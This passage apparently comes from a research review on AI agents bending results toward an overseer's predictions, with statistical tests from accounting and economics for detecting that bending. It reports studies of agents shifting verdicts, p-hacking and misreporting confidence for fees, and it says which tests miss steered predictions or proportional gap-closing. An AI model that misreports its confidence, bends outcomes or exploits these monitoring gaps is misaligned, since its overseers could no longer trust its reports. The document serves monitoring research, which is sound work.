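Claude Code can bend a verdict when told to, while Codex showed little sign of doing so. The instruction would have made an overseer look much more accurate if it predicted Claude Code's verdict, but hardly any more accurate if it predicted Claude Code's estimates.

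Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that gave the agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, without telling them to act on it. The average estimates hardly changed, and the number of verdicts supporting that belief rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With 20 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

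In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) found a much larger response to a single sentence. The agents received simulated monthly investment returns and eight variables that might predict them, and had to decide whether their own forecasting model would beat the historical average. Liu gave them the same data with three different prompts: a neutral one, one with an added sentence saying that earlier research indicated a real signal, and one with an added sentence saying that success was very unlikely.

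| Agent | "Very unlikely" | Neutral | "Real signal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Each figure is the share of 160 samples in which the agent concluded that its model would win. Nobody told the agents to agree with the added sentence, and only that sentence changed, so this is the clearest evidence here that agents tend to follow a stated expectation. The agents could also have been reasoning well, since earlier research is evidence and a careful analyst would give it some weight. An agent might treat an overseer's prediction as evidence in the same way, and its conclusions would still be bent even if it acted in good faith. The optimistic sentence also produced more positive conclusions in samples that contained no signal.

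Even without a hint, agents often find signals that aren't there. In 110 other samples with no signal, Liu's four agents wrongly concluded between 16% and 44% of the time that their model would win, while a standard statistical test wrongly found a signal in 8%. Liu then told the three commercial agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5% level, taking into account every model they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals. For a weak signal, Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate dropped from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 59% to 6%.

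An AI agent can push results across the usual threshold for publication, a p-value of at most 0.05. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data in which every true effect was zero. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analysis chosen in advance. The researchers also replayed agents on parts of a real data set and estimated that GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. On another data set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

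These agents can clearly reach a threshold by searching. How inclined they are to do so is harder to judge, because asking them for something compelling already pushes them toward significance. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, write that AI research systems search for significant results frequently "and without human direction", but the experiments above don't support so strong a claim. The paper's own tests concern people who adjust a model's prompt and settings until it gives the answer they want. On two tasks, about 73% of the adjustments that worked on one model failed on the next one released. A person can therefore bend a model's results this way, but may have to start again when the model changes.

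In a reproduction study, the published result gives the agent an exact number to aim for. Alizadeh et al. report that when Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce social science findings, access to the original paper modestly improved their performance but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. If the bias was toward the published figures, as seems likely, the agents moved their results toward a known number without being asked to.

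### Misreported confidence

A separate problem is that an agent can misreport how likely it is to succeed, which changes the prediction p but not the outcome y. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this in *The Confidence Game*, using a game in which a user can do each of a series of tasks herself or pay an AI agent to do it. Doing a task herself always works, but the effort is a greater burden to her than the agent's fee. The agent may fail. It reports high or low confidence before she decides, and if hired, it collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Its only reason to be honest is that it may lose later fees if it gets a bad reputation.

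Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true probability of success for each task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this kind of reporting removes 68% of what the user could gain from delegating.

That is good evidence that the model is inclined to misreport for pay, but it doesn't show that the model is able or inclined to bend outcomes. Misreporting and bending outcomes have opposite effects on a log. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of many tasks and reports 80%. If it only misreports, it succeeds 30% of the time and its predictions look bad, but if it finds some way to succeed 80% of the time, its predictions look excellent. In another experiment, the model had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks,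 and the incentive to win fees made its reports less calibrated.

The game also lets an agent hide its failures. The user sees an outcome only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, lose the job and keep the failure out of the log.

### When one model both predicts and acts

A model that forecasts its own success is both the overseer and the monitored agent, so it can make the forecast match the result by changing either the forecast or the work. People sometimes change the work. Buehler and colleagues found that induced predictions changed how long participants took to do a task.

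In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step of a task how confident it was of succeeding. One version of the training used recordings of the untrained model's attempts, whose outcomes were already fixed, so any improvement had to come from better prediction. The AUC for ranking steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of that gain could come from knowing how far along the attempt was, since a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments.

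In the other version the model trained on its own live attempts, so it could influence what it was predicting. Let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let c be the stated confidence. In the simplest form of the reward, the parts that depend on the outcome are

Y + 1 − (c − Y)².

With a stated confidence of c, success earns 1 + 1 − (1 − c)² and failure earns 1 − c², so success earns 2c more. The model never gains by failing on purpose, though at c = 0 it loses nothing by doing so. This result depends on how much weight the designer gives to accurate confidence. If that weight were doubled, a model with a stated confidence below 0.25 would earn more by failing, as it had predicted, than by succeeding.

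Hathidara reports that the training did not reduce task success, which is one reason to doubt that the model was making its forecasts come true. If it were, then when it attempted the same task several times, the attempts it was less confident about should also have failed more often. But it mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The study therefore gives no sign that a small model trained with this reward is inclined to bend its results toward its forecasts, though it did not test whether the model could do so.

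Current models are also rather poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, then run both prompts to check. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading statement to a simple maths problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 runs out of 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10.

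These questions test whether a model can predict its own behaviour. They don't show whether it can change its behaviour to match a prediction, or is inclined to, because it answers the question about itself separately from doing the task. Training could still link its predictions to its behaviour. When Zeng and colleagues train models to predict themselves better, they usually take the correct answers from the model's behaviour before training, so the model gets no reward for changing its behaviour to fit its predictions. In one check, they recompute the answers from the partly trained model. A model trained that way could earn reward by becoming easier to predict, without getting better at predicting.

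## How do the earnings-threshold tests work?

An agent that moves only its near misses leaves too few cases on one side of the prediction and too many on the other. Accountants test for that imbalance in company earnings, and economists do the same with exam scores, votes and incomes. All these tests assume that, without bending, the number of cases would change smoothly across the threshold, which we can't confirm from the log. They differ mainly in how they estimate that smooth distribution.

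### Bunches and notches

Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe a teacher who can raise the scores of students who fail an exam. Passing a student raises the teacher's payoff by β and each added point lowers it by κ, so the teacher helps only students within β/κ points of the pass mark (the teacher's reach). If β is 10 and κ is 2, a student who is 4 points short gets exactly the pass mark, while one who is 6 points short fails. The value of a pass differs from student to student, so some students just below the pass mark get no help. A histogram of the scores then has a bunch at the pass mark and a dip just below it.

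Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reason about companies in the same way. Meeting a target brings a fixed benefit, while the cost of adjusting earnings grows with the size of the adjustment, so managers close small shortfalls and leave large ones alone. Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Density Discontinuity Regression*, mention similar patterns elsewhere. Hedge funds report small gains much more often than small losses, and company managements' proposals to shareholders narrowly pass more often than they narrowly fail.

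A notch can occur without a bunch. Suppose students who fail may retake the exam but can't control their new scores. The new scores scatter on both sides of the pass mark, so no bunch forms, but some scores just below the mark still disappear because only students who failed retook the exam. An AI agent that retries a task whenever its first attempt scores below the prediction would leave the same pattern.

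### The Burgstahler–Dichev statistic

The standard test in accounting comes from *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997). It takes a list of N results and a threshold. The researcher chooses a bin width, places a bin edge at the threshold, and counts the results in each bin. The null hypothesis is that the expected count in a bin equals the average of the expected counts in its two neighbours. This is true if the distribution is close to a straight line across the three bins.

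Let n be the count in the bin under test, and n₁ and n₂ the counts in its neighbours. The statistic is

[n − (n₁ + n₂)/2] / s, where s² = Np(1 − p) + ¼N(q + r)(1 − q − r).

Here p is the bin's share of all cases, not a prediction, and q and r are the neighbours' shares. The first term of s² is the variance of the bin's count when each of N independent cases lands there with probability p. The second is the variance of the neighbours' combined count, divided by four because the formula halves that count.

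Suppose an accountant has 1,000 forecast errors in one-cent bins. The bin just below the threshold holds 60 cases, the bin below that holds 100, and the bin just above the threshold holds 140. The neighbours average 120, so the bin is 60 short. The two parts of s² are

1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 56.4 and ¼ × 1,000 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 45.6,

which sum to 102. So s is about 10.1, and the statistic is −60/10.1, or about −5.9. If the null hypothesis were true, only about one sample in 40 would give a value below −1.96.

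The formula for s² omits a third term, Np(q + r), which *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation* (Lahr, 2014) includes, following Takeuchi (2004). A case that lands in one bin can't land in another, so the bin's count and its neighbours' counts tend to move in opposite directions, and the difference between them varies more than the short formula allows. In the example, the missing term is 14.4, which raises s to 10.8 and changes the statistic to about −5.6. The conclusion is the same, but the short formula always makes the result look somewhat more significant than it is.

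The shortfall of 60 can also overstate the number of companies that moved. Suppose all three bins would have held 100 companies without bending, and 40 companies moved from just below the threshold to just above it. That gives the counts in the example. The 40 moved companies are now in the upper neighbour, so they raise the expected count from 100 to 120. When every moved company crosses into the next bin, the measured shortfall is one and a half times the number of moves. This doesn't cause false alarms, since nothing has moved under the null hypothesis, but it makes the numerator a poor measure of how much bending took place.

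Researchers usually also test the bin just above the threshold. If the next bin up holds 100 cases, the expected count is 80, the excess is 60, and the statistic is about +4.8. This second test provides only partly new evidence, because both statistics use the counts of 60 and 140.

Bin width matters a good deal, and accountants have argued about it for years. Burgstahler and Chuk recommend a width close to the typical reach. Much wider bins each hold many cases that nobody could have moved, and these dilute the dip. If the bins are much narrower, the dip spreads over several of them, so the depleted bin has a depleted neighbour and looks less unusual.

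A worse problem arises when the peak of the distribution is next to the threshold. A bin at the peak should hold more cases than the average of its neighbours even if nobody has moved anything, so Burgstahler and Chuk treat a significant statistic there as inconclusive. Forecast errors are especially prone to this problem, because a good forecaster's errors are most common near zero. Suppose 10,000 honest errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 6 cents. With three-cent bins, each of the two bins beside zero holds about 1,915 cases and the next ones out hold about 1,498, so the statistic is about +4.5 for both middle bins. The signs of the two statistics are still a clue, because moving cases across the threshold would make one negative and the other positive.

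When the threshold is at the peak of the distribution, researchers can instead compare how steeply the counts fall on each side. Some distributions are lopsided even without manipulation, so researchers also make this comparison for pairs of bins farther out and check whether the difference at the threshold is unusually large.

### Fitting a smooth curve

Lahr replaces the straight line across three bins with a curve fitted to the whole distribution. The curve is a kernel density estimate: the researcher places a small hump over every observation and adds the humps together. The width of the humps, called the bandwidth h, determines how smooth the curve is. A common starting value is

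h = 0.9 × A × N^(−1/5),

where A is the standard deviation or the interquartile range divided by 1.349, whichever is smaller. For 1,000 normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6 cents, h is about 1.4 cents. Lahr then adjusts it:

1. Find the point where the cumulative share of observations differs most from the cumulative share under the curve.
2. Draw many new samples from the data, with replacement, to get a confidence interval for the cumulative share at that point.
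3. Reduce the bandwidth if the curve lies outside the interval and increase it if the curve lies inside, until the curve just meets the edge.
4. Count the observations within one bandwidth on each side of the point, and compare these counts with the numbers expected under the curve.

If a share p̂ of the N observations falls in one of these strips and the curve implies a share p₀, the test statistic is √N(p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)). The null hypothesis is that the distribution is continuous, which is weaker than assuming a straight line. The researcher still chooses the shape of the humps and the confidence level. The test produces a z-value for each side and a likely location for the jump, though the researcher can fix the location in advance.

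The curve is fitted to the observed data, including any earnings that companies managed. In a large sample, the procedure selects a narrow bandwidth, so the curve can follow the dip and the bunch quite closely. Lahr accepts that, without further assumptions, the gap between the curve and the data therefore can't measure how many companies managed their earnings.

In *An Alternative Approach to Detect Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Benchmarks*, Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) sort the results from lowest to highest and fit a polynomial that predicts each result from its rank, which avoids both bins and bandwidths. They choose the polynomial's degree with a standard criterion that penalises complexity. The fitted values form a smooth version of the data, which they compare with the real results using the Mann–Whitney test. This test uses ranks, so it doesn't require a normal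 distribution. If there is a jump, the two sets should match overall but differ near the threshold.

### Estimating the density on each side

Economists need similar tests for regression discontinuity designs, which estimate the effect of something like a scholarship by comparing students just above the qualifying score with students just below it. The comparison is misleading if students can choose which side they land on. In 2008 Justin McCrary proposed estimating the density of cases at the threshold twice, once from those below it and once from those above.

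The researcher counts cases in narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. On each side, the researcher fits a straight line to the bin heights, giving more weight to bins near the threshold and none to bins more than a bandwidth h away. The heights at which the two lines reach the threshold are the estimates f₋ and f₊. The output is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

with a standard error of roughly √[(4.8/Nh)(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)] when the weights fall in a straight line with distance. The null hypothesis is θ = 0. If 1,000 cases and a bandwidth of 3 cents give densities of 0.06 per cent of earnings just below the threshold and 0.14 just above, θ is 0.85 and its standard error is about 0.20. That is more than four standard errors from zero.

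(The densities are shares of all cases per one cent of earnings, so 0.06 means 6% of the cases for each cent.)

Fitting a separate line on each side of the threshold suits forecast errors better than comparing a bin with its neighbours, because cases that moved above the threshold don't enter the estimate for the lower side. The two lines can also have different slopes, so the test doesn't count a peak at the threshold as a jump as long as both lines reach the threshold at the same height.

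Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma developed a version in 2020 that needs no bins. They fit a curve to the cumulative share of cases on each side of the threshold. The slope of each curve at the threshold gives the density there, so the test compares the two slopes. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, list the choices a researcher must still make: the degree of the polynomial, the degree of another polynomial used to correct for bias, the method of estimation, and how the weight on cases declines with distance from the threshold. The researcher also needs a bandwidth, which software can choose from the data. The test's output is the difference between the two densities divided by its standard error.

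A simpler test doesn't estimate densities. It takes the q cases nearest the threshold and checks whether they split like tosses of a fair coin, because a case very close to the threshold is about equally likely to be on either side if the density is continuous and positive there. If 28 of the nearest 40 cases are above the threshold, the two-sided p-value is about 0.017. The only tuning choice is q. A small q gives the test little data, but a large one includes cases far enough away that an ordinary slope in the distribution can make the split uneven. Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026) build on this earlier test in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* and report their results for a range of q values. They warn that a rejection is evidence of a jump in the density, not of any particular behaviour that caused it, and that failing to reject doesn't rule out manipulation.

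### Bunching estimators

Bunching estimators, which economists use to study how people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds, estimate the number of moved cases directly. The inputs are bin counts and a known threshold. The researcher excludes a window of bins around the threshold, fits a polynomial to the remaining counts, and extends it across the window to estimate how many cases each excluded bin would have held without bending. Let cⱼ be the observed count in bin j and ĉⱼ the estimated one. Then

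excess = Σ(cⱼ − ĉⱼ) over excluded bins on the favourable side, and
missing = Σ(ĉⱼ − cⱼ) over excluded bins on the unfavourable side.

The null hypothesis is that the excess is zero. The output is the excess, often divided by the estimated count at the threshold, with a standard error from resampling.

Suppose six neighbouring bins hold 100, 100, 60, 140, 100 and 100 cases, with the threshold between the 60 and the 140. A researcher who excludes those two bins and fits a line to the other four gets a flat line at 100, which implies 40 missing cases below the threshold and 40 excess cases above it. That equals the number of cases moved to produce these counts in the earlier example, whereas the Burgstahler–Dichev numerator was 60.

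The answer depends on the excluded window covering the agent's whole reach. If the 40 cases had come equally from the two bins below the threshold, the counts would be 100, 80, 80, 140, 100 and 100. A researcher who excludes only the middle two bins and fits a flat line to the rest would get a level of 95, and so find 15 missing cases and 45 excess ones. The mismatch suggests that the window is too narrow or that something else, such as a liking for round numbers, caused the bunch. Some researchers widen the window until the two totals agree. That is a sensible way to estimate the reach, but the agreement is then no longer evidence that the excess cases came from the gap.

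### Likelihood-based tests

A likelihood-based test compares how probable the data are under a smooth distribution and under one with a jump at the threshold. In the simplest case, the smooth distribution is flat near the threshold and the researcher looks only at the 200 cases in the two bins beside it. Each case has a 0.5 chance of being in the upper bin without a jump, and a 0.7 chance with the best-fitting jump. The observed split, 60 below the threshold and 140 above, is about 14 million times as probable with the jump as without it.

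*Modeling Earnings Discontinuities* (Basu and Byzalov, 2017) puts Burgstahler and Dichev's idea into a model of this kind. The later version, *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests* (Byzalov and Basu, 2018), estimates how several characteristics of a company affect its tendency to just meet a target. Byzalov and Basu report that it has only slightly more power than histogram tests to detect a jump. Its main benefit is explaining which companies produce the jump.

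Tokdar and colleagues model the size of the jump. If y is the result, t the threshold and x a list of circumstances, their density is

f(y | x) = b(y | x) × exp(−j(x) × 1[y < t]) / Z(x).

The smooth part is b, and 1[y < t] equals 1 below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Z makes the total probability equal to 1. The jump j(x) is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the density just above the threshold to the density just below it. If j(x) is 0, there is no jump, and if it is 0.85, the density just below is about 43% of the density just above.

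The inputs are the individual results and their circumstances, and the null hypothesis is that a circumstance has no effect on the jump. The researcher must choose a family of curves for b. Tokdar and colleagues use the beta family, a flexible set of curves for values between 0 and 1, and fit it only to results near the threshold. They try several window widths and keep the width whose model should predict new data best. The output is an estimate and an interval for each circumstance's effect on j.

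A simpler method, used for comparison, takes all cases within a distance Δ of the threshold and uses a regression to predict which side each one is on. The log-odds of being above the threshold are roughly the true jump j plus Δ times the slope of the log density. If the log density naturally rises by 0.05 for each cent of earnings and the window extends 10 cents each way, the regression estimates a jump of 0.5 even when there is none.

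In data on shareholder votes, the two methods gave different estimates of the effect of Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors how to vote. In the full model, the jump at the majority threshold was larger when the firm opposed management (coefficient 0.28, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.40). The simple regression gave a coefficient of −0.08. Part of the difference may arise because the full model allows only jumps in management's favour. That restriction is reasonable for votes on management's own proposals, but a validator who doesn't know which side an agent prefers would have to drop it.

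### Scores in whole numbers

Most of these tests assume that results can take any value, so exact ties with the threshold almost never happen. But test scores, error counts and logged minutes are usually whole numbers, so ties are common even when the agent ignores the prediction.

Lahr shows that rounding can make results look bent to fit a forecast. Suppose a company with a million shares earns $90,000 against a forecast of $91,000. The shortfall is a tenth of a cent per share, which rounds to zero. Rounding many such results creates a spike at zero and a gap on each side. When Lahr kept the zeros in data on analysts' forecasts, no smooth curve could fit the data. Dropping the zeros left the gap, which looked like missing cases.

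Lahr's remedy adds a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 cents to every error. This spreads the values out again, and rounding the new values recovers the old ones. But it also spreads deliberate exact matches evenly on both sides of zero. If an agent turns one-minute overruns into exact matches, and the errors in minutes are treated the same way, the jump appears at +0.5 minutes, and a test at zero could miss it.

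Brigham Frandsen's 2017 test instead counts the cases exactly at the threshold separately from those at the values immediately on either side. If the distribution is roughly a straight line across these three values, about a third of the cases at these values should be at the threshold. To allow for a curve, the researcher sets k, the largest proportion by which the count at the threshold could naturally differ from the average of the two neighbouring counts. The threshold's share should then lie between (1 − k)/(3 − k) and (1 + k)/(3 + k).

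Suppose 40 tasks finish a minute early, 90 finish exactly on the prediction, and 50 finish a minute late. With k = 0, the expected number of exact matches is 60, and 90 is about 4.7 standard deviations above that. With k = 0.2, unmanipulated outcomes could average up to 67.5 exact matches, and 90 is still about 3.5 standard deviations higher. The test produces a p-value, which depends on k.

Cerqueti and Ventura published a new method for discrete scores in July 2026. It takes its proportions from Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and so on down to 4.6% with 9. The scores don't have to follow the law, because Cerqueti and Ventura use the proportions only to decide where to divide the data.

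The tests divide each side of the threshold separately into nine zones. The zone nearest the threshold holds 30.1% of that side's cases, the next holds 17.6%, and so on outwards. The tests then discard everything outside the nearest zone and divide that zone in the same way. If a side starts with 1,000 cases, about 301 remain after the first round, 91 after the second and 27 after the third. With whole-number scores, the zones can't match the proportions exactly, and the fit gets worse as fewer cases remain. The narrowing stops when the average mismatch exceeds a set tolerance.

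One test compares how far the zone boundaries are from the threshold on each side. The other copies one side's boundaries onto the opposite side and compares the share of cases that falls within them on each side. The null hypothesis for both tests is that the two sides are mirror images.

An invented example shows how narrowing helps. Suppose agents log times to a tenth of a minute, and each of the ten minutes on either side of the threshold would naturally hold 100 cases, but 40 cases move from the minute just below the threshold to the minute just above it. In the first round, the nearest zone is about 3.3 minutes wide below the threshold and 2.7 minutes wide above. In the second round, the widths are about 1.3 and 0.7 minutes, a proportionally much larger difference.

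Cerqueti and Ventura present the method as a way to avoid discretionary choices, although someone still has to set the tolerance and the maximum number of rounds. They recommend it as a safeguard alongside the McCrary-type tests, not a replacement. That seems right, because the method rescales each side to 100% and so ignores differences in total numbers. If one side had half as many cases as the other at every distance, the zone boundaries would still match perfectly. The method could also suggest manipulation where there is none. Tasks can overrun by hours, but a task meant to take one hour can't finish hours early, so honest errors may be asymmetric enough to fail the test.

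### From earnings to an overseer

A validator can apply these tests to an overseer by using the forecast errors, where e is the outcome minus the prediction. Thresholds of 12, 30 and 200 minutes all become e = 0, so tasks with different predictions can share a histogram. The favourable side depends on what the overseer predicts. For test scores, as for earnings, it is usually zero and above. For time, cost or number of errors, it is zero and below. A task that takes exactly the predicted time meets the limit, so it is grouped with the early finishes.

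Putting all the errors in one histogram can hide bending. An agent may be able to save one minute on a half-hour task and half an hour on a ten-hour task, so no single bin width suits both. Burgstahler and Chuk had this problem with companies of different sizes, so they split the companies into four groups and used bins from $20,000 wide for the smallest to $2.5 million wide for the largest. A validator could similarly group tasks by predicted time.

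Jumps in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for finishing short tasks within the predicted time and overtime pay for exceeding it on long ones. Of the 20 short tasks nearest the threshold, 17 finish early and 3 late, while of the 20 nearest long tasks, 3 finish early and 17 late. The combined split is 20 to 20, which shows no sign of manipulation, although either group alone would have a p-value of about 0.003.

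Bugni and colleagues designed their test for thresholds that are a line or a border instead of a single point. If the validator plots the predictions in an overseer's log against the outcomes, the threshold is the diagonal where the two are equal. The test takes the cases nearest that line, groups them by their position along it, and checks the balance within each group and overall.

The next table has invented counts for tasks timed in whole minutes. Without bending, each error near zero would occur 100 times.

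| What the agent does | e = −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prediction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pushes near misses over the threshold | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| Snaps to the prediction within reach | 100 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 100 |
| Closes half of every gap | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Steers the prediction to avoid near misses | 100 | 100 | 140 | 60 | 100 |

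Threshold pushing produces the same pattern as the earnings example, but in reverse, and all the tests are suited to it. Tests that compare the two sides have more trouble with snapping. If the validator counts exact matches as early finishes, there seems to be a large jump in favour of finishing on time, though the agent has no such preference. If the validator leaves them out, 60 cases remain on each side and the jump disappears. Counting exact matches separately avoids the problem.

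| Test | Threshold pushing | Snapping |
|---|---|---|
| Burgstahler–Dichev | Yes: a dip on one side | Yes, if exact matches have their own bin: a spike with a dip on each side |
| McCrary; Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma; nearest cases | Yes | Unreliable: depends on where exact matches go |
| Bunching estimator | Yes, and estimates how many cases moved | Yes, with missing cases on both sides |
| Likelihood model with a jump | Yes, and can relate the jump to circumstances | Unreliable, unless the model includes a spike |
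| Frandsen | Yes, if moved cases land exactly on the prediction | Yes |
| Cerqueti and Ventura | Yes, if the two sides have different shapes | Unreliable if cases come equally from both sides |

None of these tests detects an agent that closes a fixed share λ of every gap, unless λ is so close to 1 that rounding turns most errors into exact matches. If the unmanaged errors have density g, the recorded errors have density g(e/(1 − λ))/(1 − λ). This density is taller and narrower than g, but it is continuous at zero whenever g is.

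A validator can detect steering only if the agent controls the prediction precisely enough to land just on the favourable side. In the table, the agent persuades the overseer to add a minute to the predictions for 40 tasks that would have finished a minute late. This produces the same errors as if the agent had worked a minute faster on those tasks, so a validator can't tell from even a very clear jump at zero whether the agent moved the outcome or the prediction.

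## What did the tests find in company earnings, and was it manipulation?

Companies report fewer small losses and more small profits than a smooth distribution would contain, which creates a jump at zero. Similar jumps appear where earnings equal the previous year's figure and where they equal the analysts' forecast. Accounting researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether managers cause these jumps. Several of the other proposed causes could also produce a jump in an AI overseer's forecast errors, even if the monitored agent ignored every prediction.

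### Jumps at three thresholds

Burgstahler and Dichev found unusually few small losses and small decreases in earnings, and unusually many small profits and small increases. They divided each company's earnings by its market value to put large and small companies in one histogram. This pattern was weaker among companies with a poor record of recent profits. Burgstahler and Chuk think such companies have less to gain from a small profit, or find it harder to produce one.

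*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) added the analysts' forecast as a third threshold. It used quarterly results from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996, measured in plain cents per share and grouped into one-cent bins. Its statistic, τ, compares the density at the threshold with the density expected from the neighbouring bins, and a value above 2 is good evidence of a jump.

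| Threshold | τ |
|---|---|
| A profit of 1 cent per share | 4.36 |
| Breaking even | 3.84 |
| Earnings in the same quarter of the previous year | 6.61 |
| The analysts' consensus forecast | 5.63 |

These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not how many companies moved. The jump at the previous year's earnings is the easiest to see because the most common result was an increase of 3 cents, so the threshold is away from the peak. Forecast errors peak at the threshold itself, zero, so the jump is harder to see in a histogram, but no neighbouring value had a τ above 2.

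Degeorge and colleagues then checked whether each jump appeared both among companies that had met another threshold and among those that had missed it. The jump at a 1-cent profit appeared in every group. The jump at the previous year's earnings disappeared among loss-making companies, and the jump at the forecast appeared only among companies that had met the other two thresholds. This order of importance, with profit first, the previous year's earnings second and the forecast third, may have changed. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, found that the jumps at zero and at the previous year's earnings had shrunk over time, while the jump at the forecast had grown.

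An AI agent may have a similar order of priorities. If it puts passing its tests ahead of finishing within the predicted time, there may be a jump in its forecast errors only on tasks where the tests passed. A validator who puts all the tasks in one histogram could miss the jump.

Degeorge and colleagues' model also helps explain why the histograms have a dip below the threshold and not an empty gap. Executives have to decide how much to adjust earnings before they know exactly what earnings will be. Some aim a little above the threshold to be safe, and some fall short anyway. In a simulation, the largest bunch was therefore slightly above the threshold. An agent that can't control its finishing time exactly might likewise aim for 28 minutes when the prediction is 30, so a validator shouldn't look only for exact matches.

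A company that borrows profit from next year should do worse next year. Degeorge and colleagues checked this for companies whose earnings were close to the previous year's and had not fallen in the final quarter.

| Change in annual earnings per share | Number of cases | Median change the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Down 1 to 5 cents | 1,143 | +13 cents |
| Unchanged or up to 4 cents higher | 2,220 | +8 cents |
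| Up 5 to 9 cents | 3,688 | +9 cents |
| Up 10 to 14 cents | 4,049 | +12 cents |

Companies that had just missed the threshold did better afterwards than those that had just met it, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001). This difference is stronger evidence of manipulation than the histogram, because the shape of one year's results contains no information about the next year's.

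### Did dividing by company size create the jumps?

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that the jumps probably came from how researchers had scaled earnings and selected companies, and from differences between profitable and loss-making companies. Durtschi and Easton (2009), a second paper with the same main title, attributed much of the effect to share prices, which relate differently to profits than to losses.

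For example, suppose 100 companies earn 1 cent a share and another 100 lose 1 cent, and investors pay $10 a share for the profitable ones and $1 for the others. Dividing earnings by the share price gives profits of 0.1% and losses of 1%. In a histogram with bins 0.5% wide, the bin just above zero holds 100 companies and the bin just below it holds none, even though small profits and small losses are equally common.

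Rounding makes scaling by share price more likely to mislead. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent. A result of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the share price, while results of 1 cent spread out over many different values. Degeorge and colleagues point out that this creates a false pile at zero, which they think probably explains the extreme dip in one of Burgstahler and Dichev's histograms. They avoided the problem in their own data on earnings changes and forecast errors by leaving out companies with very high or very low share prices instead of scaling, and the jumps were still there.

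Durtschi and Easton had also plotted unscaled earnings, in bins of $100,000, and found no jump. Burgstahler and Chuk repeated the exercise with about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009, but split the companies into four equal groups by market value. In the table, "inconclusive" means the peak of the distribution was right beside the threshold.

| Median market value | Result with $100,000 bins | Bins adjusted for size | Result with adjusted bins |
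|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5 million | Inconclusive | $20,000 | Inconclusive |
| $50 million | Jump | $100,000 | Jump |
| $235 million | No clear jump | $500,000 | Jump |
| $1,983 million | No clear jump | $2.5 million | Jump |

A bin of $100,000 suits only one of the four groups. If companies worth $2 billion can move their earnings by $2.5 million, their missing small losses are spread over 25 such bins. Putting all the companies in one histogram makes this problem worse, because most companies near zero are very small. When Burgstahler and Chuk did the same exercise with earnings per share, the bins beside zero held about 80 times as many companies from the group with the lowest share prices as from the group with the highest.

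Burgstahler and Chuk conclude that Durtschi and Easton showed only that some research designs remove the jump, not that other designs create it. A much smaller sample would also remove it. Their conclusion seems right, but nobody can directly observe how far a company can shift its earnings, so a researcher using their method could keep trying bin widths until a jump appeared. Burgstahler and Chuk reduce this risk by taking their widths from outside the data. Auditors often tolerate errors of about 5% of earnings, which is 0.25% to 0.5% of market value for a company worth 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings. A validator should also choose the bin width before looking at the prediction errors, based on how much the agent could plausibly change the outcome.

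Burgstahler and Chuk also found jumps that scaling can't explain, because they appear in unscaled earnings per share. Too few results fell just below multiples of 10 cents, and too many fell at them. Seven of the ten dips and nine of the ten bunches between 10 cents and $1.00 were statistically significant, and the jump at $1.00 was especially clear. A difference between profitable and loss-making companies can't produce a jump at $1.00, because the companies on both sides of it are profitable.

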